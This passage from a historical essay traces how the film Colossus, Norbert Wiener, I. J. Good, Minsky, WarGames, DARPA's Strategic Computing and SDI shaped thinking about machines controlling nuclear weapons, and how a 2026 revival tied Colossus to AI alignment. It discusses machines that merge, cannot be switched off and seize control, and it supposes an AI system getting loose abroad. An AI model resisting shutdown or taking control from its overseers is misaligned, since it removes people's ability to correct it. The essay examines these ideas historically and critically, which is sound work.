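Showing people a film is a stronger test. Appel and his co-authors had some participants watch a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others watch a different film, and questioned them twice. Those who had seen the robot had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, so the film seems to have made a strange technology more familiar. The result may depend on the film, because one about Colossus would not leave the same impression as one about a friendly robot. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with any of the merger stories.

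Fiction could also affect policy without changing public opinion, by influencing the few people who run campaigns or write the news. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter therefore interviewed leaders of the movement against killer robots and observed their events. She notes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely check it against what people in the field do.

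### Rediscovery in 2026

Newspapers wrote about *Colossus* again in 2026, mainly because of the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Most people who made a comparison chose Skynet. A few recalled the older machine, Colossus, including a columnist in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, in *La IA y un libro que anticipó (casi) todo* ("AI and a book that anticipated (almost) everything").

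The revival had begun before Coxon resigned. In April O'Keefe wrote in *Weather Watch*, a column in a local Californian newspaper, that a reader had telephoned to recommend the film. In June *You Probably Haven't Seen This 1970s Sci-Fi Masterpiece* (2026) called it a forgotten classic and described a failed plan to remake it. Ron Howard was to direct and Will Smith later agreed to star, but nobody has reported any progress since 2013. The article suggested that AI was changing so fast that a remake might look dated before filming ended.

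These writers all connect the film to the present, but they focus on different parts of the film. La Nación's columnist writes that Colossus is not evil and wants to save humanity, but does so by taking away people's freedom, and compares this with the problem of aligning AI systems with human values. Forbin's team reminds O'Keefe of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because it mixes boasting with warnings. In *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (CrimeReads, 2 December 2026), Keith Roysdon picks out a boy in the crowd who wears a T-shirt with the Colossus logo just before the machine announces that it rules the world. Roysdon points out that somebody has made those shirts and people are buying them.

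The comparison with alignment is the best of these. AI systems following instructions in ways their makers did not want is a real technical problem, and Jones described it clearly. The political comparison is looser. La Nación compares the US-China rivalry to the US-Soviet one, but it also mentions competition between private companies, which has no equivalent in the story. Jones's governments each build one machine in secret and deliberately give it control of their missiles. In 2026, several companies sell access to their systems, and the nuclear powers say they will keep people in charge of launch decisions.

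In an October blog post, Jim calls the film obscure and suggests it may be the most prophetic ever made. Both could be true, but predicting events is not evidence of influence, especially if few people saw the film. Prediction and influence are easy to confuse in hindsight. Someone who searches seventy years of computer stories, already knowing what happened in 2026, will find at least one that seems to have predicted it. They have no reason to mention the computer in Ascher's survey that answers generals with insults, or the many others that resemble nothing in the news.

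Joubert had just finished a computer programming course when she saw the film, and thinks this may be why it has stayed with her for 56 years. Her letter is good evidence that it made a lasting impression on one new programmer, but it doesn't show how common that reaction was, because people who saw the film at the same drive-in and soon forgot it don't write to newspapers about it. The film may well have more viewers now than it had then, since La Nación tells its readers they can watch it free on YouTube, and each article about it as a forgotten classic makes it better known. The number of these articles reflects the worries of 2026 far more than those of 1970.

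Joubert ends by asking how a novelist could have seen the problem when programmers and scientists didn't. But some scientists had seen it, and Norbert Wiener published his warnings before Jones published his novel.

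## Scientists, officials and the fear of the war machine

Norbert Wiener gave his best-known warning about fast machines to a meeting of American scientists in Chicago in December 1959, almost seven years before *Colossus* appeared. The lecture became *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which *Science* printed in May 1960.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener worried about machines that learn, because a machine that adjusts its policy based on its results may find strategies its programmer never thought of. Arthur Samuel had reported in 1959 that his draughts program could play better than he did after eight to ten hours of practice. Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but it might act before they did. If nobody can step in once the machine has started, the only safeguard is the goal it starts with, so people had better be sure they really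 want that goal.

Wiener's main example was war. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so a machine could learn about one only from war games, and in a game somebody has to decide what counts as winning. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a player gains a point for each enemy missile destroyed and loses one for each of their own missiles lost. A war that destroys 900 enemy missiles and loses 100 scores 800, even if both populations die, because deaths don't affect the score. Staying at peace scores nothing. A machine that learned from this game would attack, and Wiener feared this kind of victory on points, in which the winner doesn't survive.

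Wiener's argument did draw on fiction, but fiction much older than computers. He compared the danger to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot stop the broom he has enchanted, and to W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He had been using such fables since at least 1950. They illustrated a point he had reached from his own work on automatic control.

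Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a short article with "A Refutation" in its title. He wrote that a machine was not a genie and had no will. Any intentions it seemed to have were either its programmer's or lesser ones it had derived by following the programmer's rules. He expected machines to change some of those rules one day, and even to design better machines, but only after somebody had told them how.

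Samuel was right that a genie is a misleading comparison, since a genie has wishes of its own. But Wiener's warning does not require a machine to have such wishes, because the lesser aims that Samuel allowed are dangerous enough. Colossus could demand its link with Guardian simply because it was ordered to prevent war. Samuel was also generalising from draughts, where the rules define winning exactly, so a program that finds a surprising way to win has still done what its programmer wanted.

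### The big button

On 24 February 1964, *U.S. News & World Report* brought the argument to a much wider readership with *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener. The magazine opened by asking whether thinking machines were just science fiction. *Dr. Strangelove* had been in American cinemas for less than four weeks, but neither Wiener nor the interviewer mentioned it.

Wiener blamed people more than machines. He complained of "gadget worshipers" who wanted to leave every decision to a machine he called Tin Mike, and thought people used computers intelligently about one time in ten. He said that if machines became cleverer than people, it would be because people had stopped learning, and the result would be suicide rather than murder.

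Wiener had "no doubt" that somebody was considering whether a learning machine should decide when to push the "big button", though he gave no evidence beyond saying that such ideas were current. He objected that an expert is someone with experience, and nobody had experience of atomic war. He called the tendency to program war games with artificial measures of success "top-level foolishness". He wanted computers to show what would follow from pushing the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it. The computer in Ben Bova's 1962 story does roughly this for the American generals. When asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, Wiener said they could if people let them.

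He also described Soviet research, which he had seen for himself. He listed institutes in eight cities, from Leningrad to Tashkent, and reported the general view that the Soviets were slightly behind in hardware but ahead in the theory of automation. An American reader could easily have concluded that a Soviet Tin Mike was on the way.

Wiener's hunch that computers would store their data in substances related to genes within about ten years was wrong. His point about scoring a war has lasted better because it depends on what people ask for, not on how the machine works. He died less than a month after the interview appeared.

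### Oracles of the world

The first scientist known to have described a merger of American and Soviet machines was I. J. Good, a British statistician. He had worked with the real Colossus at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, though he could not yet say so in public. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that once a machine reached the level of a human baby, its makers could educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one, and that science would then advance explosively.

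Good thought that several such machines would save effort by acting as one, and would have an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. He saw no need to plan how the machines would communicate, because they would suggest a method. If they communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

He wanted the world to eventually have a single machine, under the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. But if the first two appeared in America and Russia, they might "meet at a summit conference, possibly via satellite communication" and presumably decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government, added "Oracles of the world unite!" and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

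Good outlines most of the plot of *Colossus* in a few sentences, four years before it was published. His machines find their own way of communicating, merge, and may end up running the world. However, his story has no missiles, and he expects it to end well. He says the machines must be properly "motivated", but doesn't explain why an American machine and a Russian one would want the same thing.

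The essay came out in a London collection of scientists' speculations, so Jones could have read it, though there is no sign that he did. Good may equally have taken the idea from fiction. In his better-known 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", he argued that a machine much cleverer than any person could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Gizmodo quotes his conclusion that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good added the condition that the machine had to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

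So by 1965 a scientist was giving novelists credit for the problem of control. Scientists also contributed to fiction. Good and the American AI researcher Marvin Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, an essay by the historian Sungook Hong, places the film of *Colossus* in a decade of alarm about hydrogen bombs, fallout and pesticides. Scientists and storytellers both lived through that alarm, so they could have reached similar fears without borrowing from each other.

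Good later became much gloomier. He had begun his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to the writer James Barrat, Good said in 1998 that "survival" should probably be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Minsky, Fredkin and the Russians

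In November 1970, a month after Universal brought the film of *Colossus* back to New York, *Life* published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a long article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist within three to eight years. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more likely.

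Darrach asked why people could not simply unplug a computer that got out of hand. Minsky replied that switching off a system that defended a country would be like cutting off its food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, and that with the American system off "they would have us at their mercy". The President in *Colossus* has nearly the same reason for wanting a machine that nobody can switch off. The article also predicted that diplomats would come to rely on computers that forecast Soviet policy by simulating either the Soviet leaders or the computers that had replaced them.

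The quotations may not be fully reliable. Minsky is said to have denied making the three-to-eight-year forecast, and Darrach got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In one of the article's most memorable lines, Minsky says that computers might keep people as pets, but McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, remembers the line from Edward Fredkin, who was also at MIT. The joke may have circulated around the laboratory.

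In an interview for McCorduck's earlier book, *Machines Who Think* (1979), Fredkin imagined two machines, Sam and George, standing close together so that they could exchange data as fast as possible. Before a person could finish asking Sam what they were discussing, the two would have said more to each other than all the people who had ever lived. Forbin's staff have the same trouble keeping up with their printout. Fredkin gave Sam and George no nationality. He brought up the Soviet Union separately, to argue that it was useless for Americans to give up AI research, because the Russians were "working on it like crazy". He also complained that his colleagues were annoyed when he raised the dangers.

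Fredkin's own remedy was for AI specialists from America, Europe and Japan to meet their counterparts from the socialist countries. He proposed this to Guri Marchuk, a deputy premier, when he visited the Soviet Union in 1984.

Real American and Soviet programs had already played each other at chess. In November 1966, the year of Jones's novel, a Stanford program began a four-game match against one from a Moscow physics institute, with people sending the moves by telegraph. The Soviet program won two games and drew the other two. Each program's goal was to beat the other, and they exchanged only moves, so joining forces would not have served either program's goal.

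### A president at the cinema

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The usual story is that a few days later he interrupted a White House meeting on nuclear weapons to describe the plot, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a secret order on protecting government communications and computers.

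White House records show that Reagan saw the film, and the declassified directive is dated, but accounts of the conversation appeared in print much later. In 1991, the journalist and Reagan biographer Lou Cannon described how the President had told members of Congress the plot. The fullest account of Vessey's part is in Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar. Nobody seems to have published minutes that record the question or the answer. The story is plausible, since Reagan often talked about films, but Vessey's reply is suspiciously neat.

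Even if the two men spoke exactly as Kaplan says, fifteen months passed before Reagan signed a directive, and officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) had wanted stronger rules for years. President Carter had issued a directive on protecting government telecommunications in 1977. The film probably gave these officials the President's attention at a useful moment, but it is doubtful that Reagan's directive depended on it.

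*WarGames* influenced policy by alerting Reagan to a danger that a government adviser had been pointing out for sixteen years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers. The film's writers consulted him while working on their script. By Kaplan's account, Ware told them that a military system might well have an open telephone line, because officers liked to work from home.

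The influence of *WarGames* on Congress is better documented. In September 1983 a House subcommittee showed a clip from the film at a hearing on computer security, where a teenage hacker from Milwaukee testified. A House report on the computer crime law of 1984 cited the film as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. The Milwaukee case, which had been in the newspapers all summer, must have influenced Congress too.

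NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of technical defences against foreign spies, criminals and terrorists who might intercept messages or get into machines. It does not mention artificial intelligence or the launching of missiles. Washington responded to the film's break-in but not to its warning about putting a computer in charge of missiles. In the same months, the Pentagon was asking for money to give computers a larger part in military decisions.

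### The Pentagon's case for thinking machines

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the Pentagon's more speculative research, published its Strategic Computing Plan on 28 October 1983. DARPA sought $600 million over five years, mainly for AI and faster hardware. The Army would get self-driving vehicles, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a "battle management system" that forecast events and suggested what to do.

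DARPA argued that faster weapons made battles unfold faster, so commanders needed computers. But battles were also becoming less predictable, and ordinary computers could not handle situations their programmers had not foreseen. People would have to handle those situations but could not keep up, so DARPA concluded that computers must become flexible enough to cope with surprises. For defence against nuclear missiles, it expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, because people would have no time to act.

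Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that computer scientists in California had founded in the early 1980s, published the best-known reply, written by Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. Computers and People, which had published Ascher's survey of fictional computers in 1962 under an earlier name, reprinted the reply from a professional journal in 1985. The 1985 issue had Arthur C. Clarke on the cover and an editor's note inviting articles about computers and nuclear weapons.

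Ornstein, Smith and Suchman didn't deny that AI was useful, and they agreed with DARPA about the speed and confusion of modern war. They objected that perhaps nobody, human or machine, could make reliable decisions in such conditions, so a plan that promised such decisions would give politicians false confidence. They cited the false alarms caused by the moon, a faulty chip, a training tape and a flock of geese. People with common sense had caught every one because they had time.

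They thought computers lacked common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions does not have to explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, because the friend can draw on a lifetime of experience. They argued that nobody can list that experience in advance, and that the expert systems of the day, which applied rules collected from specialists, had less common sense than a small child. This argument is weaker now, because today's AI systems learn from huge amounts of text instead of hand-written rules and can deal with a fallen tree quite well. The argument about false confidence does not depend on how clever the computer is.

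The article also quotes a newspaper report of a Senate hearing in April 1984 on plans for lasers in space. Officials told the senators that the lasers would have to fire so soon after a Soviet launch that a computer might have to make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot, for president. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, Robert Cooper, the head of DARPA, replied that the technology might prevent the president from making one. Biden said he was now convinced that he did not want Cooper running the programme. Forty years later, as President, Biden agreed with Xi Jinping that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

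The senators did cite science fiction, but they used a friendly robot to make the officials look silly. *Colossus* would have suited their argument better, but perhaps none of them had seen it.

In 1984 Clifford Johnson, who managed computers at Stanford University, sued the Secretary of Defense over launch on warning. He argued that the policy left so little time that computers would in effect decide whether to go to war, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. The courts declined to settle the question.

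### Parnas and missile defence

The lasers belonged to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which grew out of Reagan's televised speech of 23 March 1983. *War Stars* (Franklin, 1988), a history of imaginary and real superweapons, opens with the speech's most famous passage, in which Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics nicknamed the programme Star Wars. Some have traced it to *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film in which Reagan, then an actor, protects a ray that brings down aircraft. There is little evidence for that link beyond the resemblance, whereas there is at least testimony that Reagan talked about *WarGames*.

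David Parnas, a software engineer in Canada, joined the SDI's advisory panel on computing, which paid $1,000 a day, and resigned in June 1985. He had worked on software for the US Navy and did not object to military research. He explained in a set of short essays why he thought nobody could ever trust the SDI software.

The program would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing for certain what either looked like. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, because that would take a full nuclear attack. Large programs usually become reliable through years of use and repair, but this one would have to work the first time, in a battle too short for repairs. Estimates of its length ran to about ten million lines, some forty times the length of the first SAGE program. If one error in every 10,000 lines survived testing (an invented figure), the program would still contain 1,000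 errors when the battle began. Parnas did not expect AI to help, since rules collected by watching human experts tended to be incomplete and inconsistent.

That December, the panel he had left reported that the software was feasible, provided that the Pentagon designed the whole system around it. Groups of satellites could fight almost independently, so no single program would have to be perfect and a failure in one group would not disable the rest. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of size, but it does much less to solve the problem of testing, because nobody could observe the groups together under a real attack either.

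The SDI computer was less dangerous than Colossus because an interceptor fired by mistake does much less harm than a nuclear missile. The danger lay in how the Soviet side might react. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken argued that both countries had tightly connected their warning systems to their weapons. If one side went on alert, the other would detect a possible preparation for attack and go on alert too, which the first side would then detect. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books compared the American system to a "great microchip beast" with one impulse, to destroy "the only other beast of its kind". Bracken feared that the two systems would start a war because neither side could tell what the other's alerts meant, whereas the machines in *Colossus* become dangerous by joining forces.

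Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion over ten years and ended in 1993 without producing the general machine intelligence that DARPA had hoped for. In *Strategic Computing*, a history commissioned by DARPA, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe a meeting in November 1992 with Stephen Squires, who ran one of the agency's computing offices. He told them the world was in a "Seldon crisis", a phrase from Asimov's *Foundation* books, in which a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and founds a colony that has to survive a series of crises. Roland and Shiman took Squires to mean that he and his colleagues were bringing in a new era of civilisation. Squires clearly did think about his work through science fiction, and it made him more confident. But he made this remark nine years after the programme began, so it cannot explain why DARPA started the programme.

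### The bomb as a model for AI policy

In AI policy debates today, people looking for a Cold War warning usually turn to the history of the bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. They include proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival countries threaten sabotage to deter each other from building a dominant AI.

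Hatz argues that comparing the two technologies can be useful because of their differences, though critics often say they are too different to compare. Working out why inspectors who count uranium could not count software helps show what an AI treaty would need. Several of the works conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that a rival will reject any scheme that appears to lock in one country's lead. By contrast, the superpowers agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons once each could destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have such weapons. Hatz also thinks that the bold proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold ones now. Her defence is persuasive for researchers who look closely at the history, but less so for politicians who use the comparison as a slogan.

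AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. A bomb needs rare, radioactive material, while a trained AI system is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Some researchers therefore want to control the advanced chips that AI needs, since only a few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than uranium, and controlling them does little once somebody has released or stolen a finished system. There has also been no AI event like Hiroshima, which convinced every government of the danger at once.

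The United States and China have already borrowed one nuclear precedent, the hotline of 1963, for the AI incident channel announced in September 2026. The hotline joined two leaders who each controlled their own country's missiles. If an American company's AI system got loose in China, the President might have to ask the company what had happened before he could tell Beijing anything, and he might not be able to stop the system himself. A hotline also depends on both sides recognising an emergency. A missile launch is hard to mistake for routine activity, but an AI system that breaks into a foreign computer may look just like a human hacker, and each government would have reason to suspect the other of sending it. One of the studies Hatz reviews, on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing, found that more complicated technology required more trust between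 the two sides, because explaining it meant giving away secrets. AI is likely to pose the same problem.

Most of this work treats AI like nuclear weapons, as a dangerous technology that governments must keep from spreading. Hatz left out articles that argue for extending existing treaties to AI in weapons or in military decisions, which was sensible for her purpose. But in *Colossus* the computer controls the nuclear weapons. A government could adopt every proposal for inspecting chips and still connect an AI system to its early-warning network. Likewise, an agreement to keep people in charge of launches would not stop a company from losing control of its software.
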